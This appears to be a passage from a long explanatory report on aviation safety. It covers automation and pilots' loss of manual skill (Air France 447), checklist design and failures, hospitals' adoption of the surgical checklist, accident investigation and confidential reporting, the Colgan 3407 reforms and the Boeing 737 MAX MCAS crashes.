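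When the captain returned about five seconds later, the aircraft was descending at roughly 10,000 feet per minute and the wing was meeting the air at more than 40 degrees. The stall warning stopped at around the same moment, because the computers reject the angle readings when the measured speed is very low. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28 with its nose 16 degrees up, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. The captain had been back in the cockpit for less than three minutes, while Bainbridge's plant operators took at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for the process.

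The copilot's first movements of the controls were a failure of manual skill. BEA calls them abrupt and excessive for high altitude, and attributes them to the shock of the autopilot disconnecting, a lack of practice at that height and the unfamiliar response of the controls. He may also have been trying to regain about 300 feet that his altimeter wrongly showed he had lost. The investigators could not establish why he kept the nose up for so long. They suggest, among other possibilities, that he was absorbed in keeping the wings level or was half-consciously acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

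His training had covered the fault but had not prepared him well for this situation. Both copilots had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise took place at low altitude, where the main danger is hitting the ground, and neither pilot applied the procedure when the fault occurred in the cruise. Passing the exercise was poor evidence that they could recognise the same emergency at high altitude.

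The displays made the fault harder to identify. The crew received no message that their airspeed readings were unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, so the crew could have thought the danger was flying too fast and that raising the nose was sensible. The pilot in the left-hand seat could not easily see how far his colleague was pulling the sidestick. Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had deficiencies and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash, according to AVweb, but EASA had decided not to make the change mandatory.

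Crew coordination failed in ways that resemble flight 173. The captain had implicitly made the copilot in the right-hand seat his deputy, although the other copilot had more than twice as many flying hours, and he did not explain this to the two of them together. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced copilot took the lead without formally taking command. He read out messages in a disorganised way when he should have been watching the flight path, and the copilot who was flying never said what he was trying to do.

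Training and displays probably mattered more than these pilots' individual weaknesses. BEA examined earlier flights that lost their airspeed readings and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. But those crews kept control of their aircraft, so losing the readings did not make a crash inevitable.

### How much skill pilots lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew an arrival, an approach and a go-around with varying amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but never gave advice or pointed out mistakes, which made the test harder than a normal flight.

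The 16 pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. During the arrival, they strayed more than ten knots from the assigned speed 8 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, 23 per cent when steering by hand with the computer's guidance, and 15 per cent when steering by hand without it. With so few pilots, these differences could be due to chance. They had more trouble in the busier go-around, where they missed 38 per cent of their speed assignments in one of the hand-flown conditions. Only two of the 16 said they sometimes practised without the autopilot or the computer's guidance.

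The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flying requires. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, a method they had all learned but no longer practised. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum height, and six did not fly the published heading after going around. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

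In another test, the researchers blocked the simulator's airspeed sensors, much as ice had on flight 447, and disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 diagnosed it. But 15 also followed the false reading until they set off the stall warning. Unlike the copilot on flight 447, 14 of them lowered the nose at the first warning, though only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning four or more times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others.

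Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 per cent of the time when they were flying by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits Bainbridge's account of monitoring, but in a sample of 16 the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8, and a correlation does not prove that mind-wandering caused the errors. The researchers also had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they could measure how well the pilots flew but not how much skill they had lost.

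*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) used a larger sample of 126 pilots, whom a European airline picked at random from its crews. Each flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a simulator, with gusty wind and cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and the computer's steering guidance failed eight minutes before touchdown. Short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous month, and long-haul pilots two to four. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, even though they averaged about 11,200 flying hours and the short-haul pilots 6,800. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did.

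The comparison is imperfect because the short-haul pilots flew an A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots flew an A340 simulator. Haslbeck and colleagues, who later analysed the same flights in more detail, acknowledge that the aircraft could explain part of the difference between the groups. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, so they probably do not explain all of it.

These results are compatible with the NASA ones because Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as a guidance needle moving all the way to the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann also measured small deviations, which can show a loss of skill in pilots who still land safely.

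For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, on a five-point scale where 4 was the standard for a US airline licence. Yet 80 per cent of them had said that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Working airline pilots have to pass regular checks, so those checks were probably not testing the same skills.

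### What regulators have done

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found manual-handling errors in more than 60 per cent of the accident reports it reviewed. It had chosen reports relevant to automation and control of the flight path, so the figure does not apply to accidents in general. Almost every group it interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines did not usually collect it.

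Accident reports also leave out most of what pilots do well. Observers on normal flights found that only one in ten went exactly as the crew had planned and entered in the computer, and that crews dealt with a malfunction on one in five. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues that specialists too often treat variation in human performance as a liability, when most of their own safety measures depend on people adapting. This is a fair objection to judging pilots by their errors alone, but relying on pilots to adapt makes their loss of skill more worrying, because they need knowledge and practice to do it well.

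The working group recommended that pilots have opportunities to practise manual flying, that training and checks address it directly, and that airlines' policies support it. It also asked for guidance on malfunctions that no procedure covers. The FAA had already issued a safety alert in January 2013 encouraging airlines to promote manual flying. That November it published a rule requiring simulator training in manually flown arrivals and departures, slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, and recovery from stalls and upsets. An upset is an unsafe condition, such as an extreme nose or bank angle, that may lead to a loss of control. The rule covers much of what went wrong on flight 447, but airlines had until 2019 to comply.

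Three years after the alert, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Senior officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but nobody had analysed industry-wide data to check this. Only two of the nine airlines in the audit had studied how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely if ever encountered.

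The auditors also found that only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, and that none of the nine airlines' programmes specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying. They asked the FAA to develop measures of how well pilots monitor, and standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. The agency agreed to define monitoring duties but rejected measures as the basis for training. On manual practice, it pointed to its 2013 rule without explaining how it knew the new exercises would be enough.

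The FAA's 2022 guidance on flight path management advises airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually and to train them in monitoring. European rules require upset training for new airline pilots and in airlines' recurrent courses. Regulators can confirm that an airline's training programme contains a compulsory exercise, but they have a harder time telling whether pilots follow advice to fly by hand, or whether they still have the skill months after a simulator session.

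The effect on safety is even harder to establish. As with crew resource management, accidents are so rare that researchers would need many years of records, and other improvements over that time would make the effect of training hard to isolate. Researchers could get an earlier answer from simulator experiments. They could surprise pilots with an airspeed failure during cruise before the new training and again a year after it, then compare them with pilots who had practised something else.

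## How do checklists work in cockpits, and what happened when hospitals copied them?

Even a well-trained, recently examined pilot can forget to set the flaps. Checklists exist to catch such lapses. The usual story is that they began with the Boeing Model 299, a prototype bomber that crashed at Wright Field in Ohio on 30 October 1935. It climbed steeply after take-off, stalled and fell because the crew had not released a lock that held part of the tail still while the aircraft was parked. Two of the five people on board died. Army pilots decided that flying the aircraft involved too many steps to remember, so they wrote short checklists. The aircraft later went into service as the B-17.

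Checklists existed before the crash, though it probably did a lot to spread them. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a report for NASA, mentions that US Air Service aeroplanes carried them in 1920. One item warned pilots not to trust any altitude instrument.

### Two ways to use a list

A crew can use a checklist as a "do-list" that directs each action. One pilot reads out an item, the other does it and announces the result, and they move on to the next. This fixes the order of the work, but if an interruption makes the crew skip a step, nothing later in the procedure will reveal the omission.

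Most airlines prefer a method called challenge and response, at least for the checks before take-off and landing. The crew first sets up the aircraft from memory, then uses the list to confirm the most important settings. One pilot reads out an item (the challenge), both look at the control or display, and the other pilot states how it is set (the response). If the crew forgot to set an item on the list, the mistake goes unnoticed only if both pilots also miss it during the check.

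Airlines also have checklists for failures, such as the engine checklist that the crew of flight 1549 used. Pilots mostly use these as instructions to follow, since nobody can remember the steps for every fault. They rarely need them in flight and know that a mistake could be fatal. But they tend to stop taking the routine lists seriously, because they may run those up to ten times a day on short flights and nearly always find everything in order.

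### What belongs on the list

US rules require a cockpit checklist to include every item that crews must check for safety before starting the engines, taking off or landing, and in emergencies. In 1990 the rules left almost everything else to each airline and its assigned FAA inspector, and checklists varied widely. One airline had its Boeing 757 crews check 50 items between starting the engines and taking off, while another had them check 13.

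Boeing favoured short checklists. Its 757 list included only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation, and left out anything the aircraft's computers would warn about. Pilots are more likely to rush a longer list or skip parts of it, even though it looks safer. One airline's DC-9 list had 81 items to complete before take-off, and its pilots told Degani and Wiener they were worried about poor checklist discipline on short flights.

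Checklists grow because adding an item is an easy way to show that someone has dealt with a problem. After two 757s at one airline landed with flight attendants standing in the aisle, the FAA's inspector had crews manually switch on a cabin sign that had previously come on automatically, and added this step to the landing checklist. Each addition may be sensible, but together they make the critical items easier to miss. Yet no one has a precise test for which items are critical, and an airline that leaves something off will find that hard to defend after an accident.

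### Northwest flight 255

On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. When extended, these movable panels on the back and front edges of the wings provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft barely climbed, and its left wing hit a light pole beyond the runway. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground.

The crew never ran the taxi checklist, which began with the flaps and slats, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988). First officers at Northwest normally extended the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi. On this flight, the first officer was instead listening to new airport information. He then had to check whether the aircraft was light enough for a shorter runway, because controllers had changed the direction of take-offs. The captain also missed a turn. By the time the crew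 had dealt with all this, they had passed the part of the airport where they usually ran the checklist, and the investigators believe the crew thought they had already done it.

Northwest had a safeguard against this. The captain was supposed to call for each checklist by name, and if he didn't, the first officer was supposed to ask whether he was ready for it. But the captain called only for the first checklist, and the first officer began others without asking, so the remaining checklists depended on one person's memory. The two men seemed comfortable working this way, which suggested to the NTSB that other pilots they had flown with did the same.

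An automatic warning should have sounded when the crew applied power for take-off, but the warning unit had no electricity. The investigators never found out why. The unit had a light that showed internal faults but not a loss of incoming power.

Degani and Wiener later recommended putting the most critical items first on a checklist, when the crew is less likely to be interrupted. Northwest's taxi checklist already did this, but it didn't help because nobody started the checklist. Crews have a natural cue to start the checklist before engine start when the cabin door closes, and the one before take-off when they reach the edge of the runway. The taxi checklist had no such cue, and nothing on the printed card showed whether the crew had done it.

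### How crews misuse checklists

Wiener testified at the inquiry into flight 255 that he knew of no human factors research on how to design a checklist. For their NASA report, he and Degani studied how crews used checklists. They observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, without telling the crews what they were looking for, and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines.

Some crews recited the list from memory, and a few pilots touched the card without taking it out of its slot. Others read several items at once and got several answers back. Pilots often gave the correct response as soon as they heard the challenge, without looking at the control. On one leg, two of the six Boeing 757 crews that Degani observed skipped the in-flight checklists altogether. In both cases the captain was the pilot monitoring, and the first officer said nothing about the omission. The sample is too small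 to show how common any of this was in the industry, but the crews knew someone was watching them, so they may have been more careful than usual.

A crew can also go through every item aloud and still miss the problem. In August 1988 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth after trying to take off without its flaps and slats set. When the flight engineer called out "flaps", the first officer gave the expected response in less than a second, too quickly to have checked properly. The FAA's *Facts of the Accident* lists 14 deaths and attributes the crash to poor cockpit discipline and the failure of the take-off warning. Many pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one, because they were used to seeing it there.

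Airlines can help prevent some of these errors by requiring pilots to read out the actual setting, such as "flaps fifteen", because pilots can easily say "set" or "checked" without looking. A checklist can also mark which items are finished. Degani and Wiener cite an estimate from nuclear power plants that people miss about ten items in a thousand without such marks and three in a thousand with them.

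Electronic checklists can mark finished items automatically. According to Boorman (2001), they were developed mainly to prevent the errors crews make with paper lists. Boeing began designing one for the 777 in 1990. The Airbus A320 already had a short version for take-off and landing. Its computers detect whether the crew has completed each item, so a pilot can't clear it just by giving the right answer.

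### Surgery adopts the checklist

Surgery is a good test of whether checklists work outside aviation, because hospitals in many countries adopted the same list within a few years and researchers counted patient deaths. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) traces surgical checklists back to flight safety.

The best-known version is the World Health Organization's (WHO) 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist. The team goes through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the part of the body they will operate on, and any allergies. Before the first cut, they check that everyone has introduced themselves by name and role and that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. The surgeon also describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that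 no needles or sponges are missing, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

Much of this is like challenge and response, because it confirms steps that staff should already have taken. But the list also makes the team talk through the operation, which airline crews normally do in a separate briefing.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the list in eight hospitals, from Toronto and London to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with a major complication fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

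Governments adopted the surgical checklist without waiting for more evidence. The Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reported that the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national programmes that January, the month the study came out. Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted". *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* reports that a national safety agency told every hospital in England and Wales to adopt the checklist by February 2010.

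The Canadian province of Ontario also pushed its hospitals to use a checklist, and from July 2010 it required them to publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering about 216,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

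### How far the two studies disagree

The Haynes and Ontario results for deaths differ less than they seem to. In the four hospitals in high-income countries that Haynes's team studied, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. Deaths fell clearly only in the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase, so it allows for a modest benefit but practically rules out a fall of nearly half.

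The disagreement over complications is harder to explain. Complication rates fell from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent in the richer hospitals of the first study, but hardly changed in Ontario. In the first study, trained data collectors followed patients through their medical charts. Urbach's team used administrative records, which miss many complications, and this could explain why Ontario's rates were lower overall. But if the records missed about the same share before and after the checklist was introduced, a drop of nearly a third should still have been visible.

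Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals that went without the checklist, so other changes could have affected both results. The eight-hospital study was also much smaller, with about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. Its staff knew they were being studied, which may have made them work more carefully. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room didn't account for the improvement, but teams without an observer still knew about the study.

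Randomised trials deal with some of these problems. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stepped-wedge design, in which surgical units adopt the checklist one after another in random order until all use it. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* reports that nurses recorded whether teams used the list, and that patient outcomes came from hospital databases. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but this could have been due to chance.

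*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, points out weaknesses in the Norwegian trial. The two groups had different kinds of surgery. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the operations that were supposed to use the checklist, because the teams had not followed it. If teams tended to skip the checklist when a patient was in serious trouble, excluding those operations would make it look more effective than it was. However, the checklist group also had more emergency operations, which would make the checklist look less effective.

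The review also covers a trial that randomly assigned 700 patients at a hospital in India to surgery with or without the checklist. Fewer patients died in the checklist group, though the overall complication rate was about the same. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in and may have carried habits from one group to the other.

These trials make it unlikely that the benefit in the first study came entirely from its weak design. They don't establish how large the benefit is, and the rest of the evidence may not help much, because a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, found that many studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. Better trials are also difficult to run now. In Norway, for example, the WHO checklist is compulsory in operating rooms, so *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* had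 to test other checklists in addition to it.

### Did the hospitals really use it?

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but the figures were self-reported and public. Lucian Leape, a Harvard physician and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study that the most likely reason for the result was that teams had not really used the checklist.

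Pickering and colleagues (2013) saw the same problem when they watched 294 operations at five UK hospitals. Teams attempted the checks before the first cut in 87 per cent of operations, but the final checks in only 9 per cent. Even when teams did the checks before the first cut, they covered all the required information only 55 per cent of the time, and some team members were often missing. A fully ticked form would not show most of these failures, just as the recording of the Delta crew's checklist would have sounded correct to anyone who didn't know where the flaps were.

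Poor implementation is therefore a plausible explanation for the Ontario result. But if supporters of the checklist can blame every disappointing result on hospitals that didn't use it properly, no result could count against it. They need evidence that better implementation leads to better results.

A 2017 study led by Haynes examined a voluntary programme in South Carolina that helped hospitals adapt a surgical checklist, train their staff and track their progress. In the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.4 per cent in 2010 to 2.8 per cent in 2013. In the other 44 hospitals, they went from 3.5 to 3.7 per cent. This comparison is better than a simple before-and-after study, but hospitals motivated to finish a long voluntary programme may have been improving in other ways.

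### The list or the conversation

Another possibility is that the checklist works mainly by getting the team to talk. A nurse who has already spoken during the introductions may find it easier to speak up when something looks wrong. If so, a hospital where staff tick every box without talking to each other could get little benefit.

The first study offers a partial test, because the researchers recorded six of the safety steps at each hospital. At one high-income hospital, teams completed all six for 94 per cent of patients before and after they started using the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. At another, complications fell from 7.5 to 5.5 per cent even though teams completed all six slightly less often. Changes in how often teams completed these steps can't explain the improvements. The introductions and briefings might, but the researchers couldn't measure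 how often teams did them. Chance or the effect of being studied could also be responsible.

By contrast, at another of the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The simplest explanation is that patients got a drug they had often been missing. This hospital improved by far the most, but the complication rate across the other seven also fell, from about 10 to 7 per cent.

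The checklist probably helps different hospitals in different ways. A hospital where staff often forget antibiotics can gain a lot from a reminder. One where staff already do the basic steps reliably has less to gain from the list itself, so its results depend more on whether the team has a real conversation. This may partly explain why Ontario saw so little change.

### What the hospitals left behind

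Besides the checklist, each of the eight hospitals in the first study had a local project leader, management support and staff training. The researchers also told each leader where the hospital was falling short. At three of the hospitals, the checklist led staff to give antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. A government order to use the checklist doesn't provide any of this.

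An FAA inspector approves an airline's checklist for each type of aircraft, pilots practise it in simulators, and examiners watch them use it on ordinary flights. The procedure also specifies who starts the checklist and who must speak up if nobody does. For hospitals, the WHO's implementation manual recommends putting one person, often a nurse, in charge of the checklist. That person should hold up the operation until the team has dealt with each item. The manual warns that this may irritate colleagues. A nurse who expects an angry reaction from a senior surgeon may let an item go. Healthcare also lacks the well-funded central bodies that oversee safety in aviation, as Ong and colleagues note, and patients vary far more than aircraft of the same type.

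Copying the checklist without the training and authority around it may therefore still help, but the benefit is smaller and less certain. Training and authority don't guarantee a benefit either. Northwest had an approved checklist, trained pilots and a clear rule about who should start the checklist, but the crew of flight 255 had apparently got used to ignoring that rule.

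## How does aviation learn from accidents and near misses, and where has that failed?

Other airlines could learn from the crash of flight 255 because investigators worked out what had happened and published their findings. Nearly every country has agreed to investigate airline accidents this way under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that also created ICAO. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that prevention is the only aim of an Annex 13 investigation. Countries must keep any proceedings about blame or liability separate from it, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015).

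Investigators trying to prevent accidents have to find out why a pilot's mistake was easy to make and why nobody caught it, whereas an inquiry into blame can stop once it finds the mistake. Witnesses may also speak more freely when the aim is prevention, though prosecutors in countries such as France still run their own criminal inquiries.

Under Annex 13, the country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can take part, as can the airline's home country. A country that lost citizens can send an expert. Annex 13 also requires investigators to be independent. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, credits this requirement with helping them review crucial evidence and reach conclusions about the cause.

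### Investigators who can't give orders

The NTSB has been independent of the US Department of Transportation since 1975. The department includes the FAA, which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. If the FAA investigated accidents, it would often have to judge its own decisions.

Much of the evidence comes from two crash-resistant recorders. The flight data recorder stores hundreds of measurements, such as speed, height and the positions of the controls, for at least the last 25 hours of flying. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech, warnings and background noise, but on most US airliners it keeps only the last two hours.

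These recordings can change who seems to be at fault. Seventeen seconds before a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner. The helicopter's voice recorder showed that someone on board had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction, the chairwoman of the National Transportation Safety Board told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Without that recording, investigators might have concluded that the crew heard the instruction and ignored it.

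At the end of a major investigation, the members of the NTSB vote on a statement of probable cause and on recommendations. They cannot make anyone follow the recommendations. The NTSB told the Senate in 2019 that it does not set operating standards or certify organisations, people or equipment. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to it, but it can reject the recommendation.

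Accident investigators can recommend changes but don't write the rules, so good advice can go unused for years. But this separation lets them recommend what they think is safest without having to decide who will pay for it. It also keeps them from having to investigate accidents that happened under their own rules.

### Reporting the accident that didn't happen

A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, can teach the same lesson as an accident if other people hear about it. On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, outside Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction and barely missed the mountain, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting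 Model*. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The FAA wanted pilots to report such events, but they had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no regulatory or enforcement role, to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 (FAA, *NASA Reporting*). The FAA pays for most of the work, and NASA guarantees confidentiality. NASA also pays for the system's director, which NASA (2017) says protects its independence.

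Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send in reports. Analysts read each one and alert the people responsible if the hazard is critical. They remove identifying details from the reports they select for a public database. Under 20 per cent of reports are added to it, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

The FAA may not use an ASRS report to take action against the person who sent it. If the agency learns of a violation another way, it can still record it but will normally waive the fine or suspension. To qualify for this waiver, the reporter must have broken the rule unintentionally and sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. According to NASA (2021), the FAA must also not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

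The system does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. The waiver also excludes violations that reveal a lack of competence. Without these limits, a pilot could avoid a penalty for a crash by reporting it first.

People choose whether to report, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often something happens. NASA describes ASRS as a way to pick up "weak" signals and generate hypotheses, and says it is not a system for whistleblowing or enforcement.

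### What aircraft record on ordinary flights

Routine flight-data monitoring fills part of this gap. Airlines copy data from ordinary flights and use software to find breaches of set limits, such as flying too fast at 1,000 feet or extending the flaps late. A cluster of steep approaches at one airport may mean that the procedure there needs changing, even though a single steep approach may mean little. The software also catches events that the crew did not notice or did not want to report. US airlines run these programmes voluntarily, usually under agreements that restrict managers' use of the data to punish individual pilots.

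An FAA-supported programme called ASIAS pools such data from many airlines with safety reports and radar records. MITRE, a non-profit research company, removes identifying details from the airlines' data and looks for patterns. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). However, one airline told the investigators that its data took three to six months to appear in ASIAS.

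### From Colgan flight 3407 to a law

On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its crew let the speed fall too far. The control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. The captain should have lowered the nose and applied full power. Instead he pulled the column back, and kept pulling when an automatic device pushed it forward to lower the nose. The first officer retracted the flaps without asking him, which made recovery harder. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

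The NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause, but it also examined what led up to it. The crew had been chatting at a stage when the rules allow only talk about the flight, and both pilots were probably tired. The captain had failed several flying tests during his career, and Colgan did not know about all of them. Airline training at the time covered the first signs of a stall, but not how to recover from a full one.

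The victims' families lobbied Congress, which passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act in 2010. The act required the FAA to write new rules on pilots' rest, set up a database of pilots' training and test records, and make airlines train crews to handle stalls. The stall requirement led to the FAA's 2013 rule on simulator training. The act also required first officers to hold an airline transport pilot licence, which normally takes 1,500 flying hours. Previously, they needed only a commercial licence, which takes about 250 hours. The FAA allows lower totals for military pilots and for graduates of some aviation degree programmes.

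Critics of the 1,500-hour rule object that both Colgan pilots already had more than that, the captain about 3,400 hours and the first officer about 2,200. The NTSB did not recommend a higher minimum after the crash. Regional airlines add that the rule makes it harder to find pilots, and that candidates often build their hours by teaching beginners in small aircraft, which may do little to prepare them for an airliner.

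Supporters reply that the rule applies when an airline hires a pilot, and that Colgan hired both pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours. The captain had about 600 and the first officer was just short of the limit. The rule would barely have delayed the first officer, though. It would have delayed the captain longer, but he still pulled the wrong way when he had more than five times the hours he had when Colgan hired him.

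A more convincing argument is that the minimum hours were only one part of the law, and that Congress did not rely on them to teach pilots to recover from a stall. Supporters also point out that accidents on US airlines killed only two passengers from the Colgan crash until January 2025. But the law changed rest, record-keeping and training at about the same time as it raised the minimum hours, so we cannot tell from this record which change helped. No passengers died in US airline crashes in 2007 or 2008, before the law existed. The case for the stall training is stronger than the case for the hours because the training addresses the mistake the captain made.

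### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to raise the nose further when the wing was already meeting the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to counter this. If the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot could stop it with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS started again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later.

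The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but Boeing delivered it with MCAS relying on only one at a time. A Boeing employee had asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flying to Jakarta met this fault and survived. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the others how to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. After landing, the captain reported several warnings, but not that the stabiliser had moved or that the crew had used switches to stop it. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java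 Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. Federal guidelines allowed four seconds for a response. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. That was a good reason to test the assumption, although one slow response does not establish how most pilots would behave.

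Boeing's later simulator tests also made the problem too easy to identify. They moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS. On the Lion Air flights, that false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts that the two pilots' speed and height displays disagreed. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) concludes that Boeing had not adequately considered how several warnings at once might affect pilots, and compares the pilots' situation to that of the crew of Air France flight 447.

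The FAA relied on Boeing for much of the checking. It authorises some Boeing employees to confirm on its behalf that designs meet its rules. These employees know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four of the authorised employees knew about the ten-second test, but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

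In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA would struggle to check every part of an airliner itself, so it probably has to delegate some of the work. But it also depended on Boeing to say which parts were new or dangerous enough to need its attention.

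After the Lion Air crash, investigators quickly identified the false sensor reading. Within nine days, the FAA had ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with it. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

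On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew apparently cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as the new instructions required, but by then they had to pull hard on the controls to stay level. They seem to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. Three days later the FAA grounded the MAX, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

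Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report emphasized MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. Both countries had some stake in the findings, since Ethiopia's government owned the airline and the aircraft was designed, built and certified in the United States.

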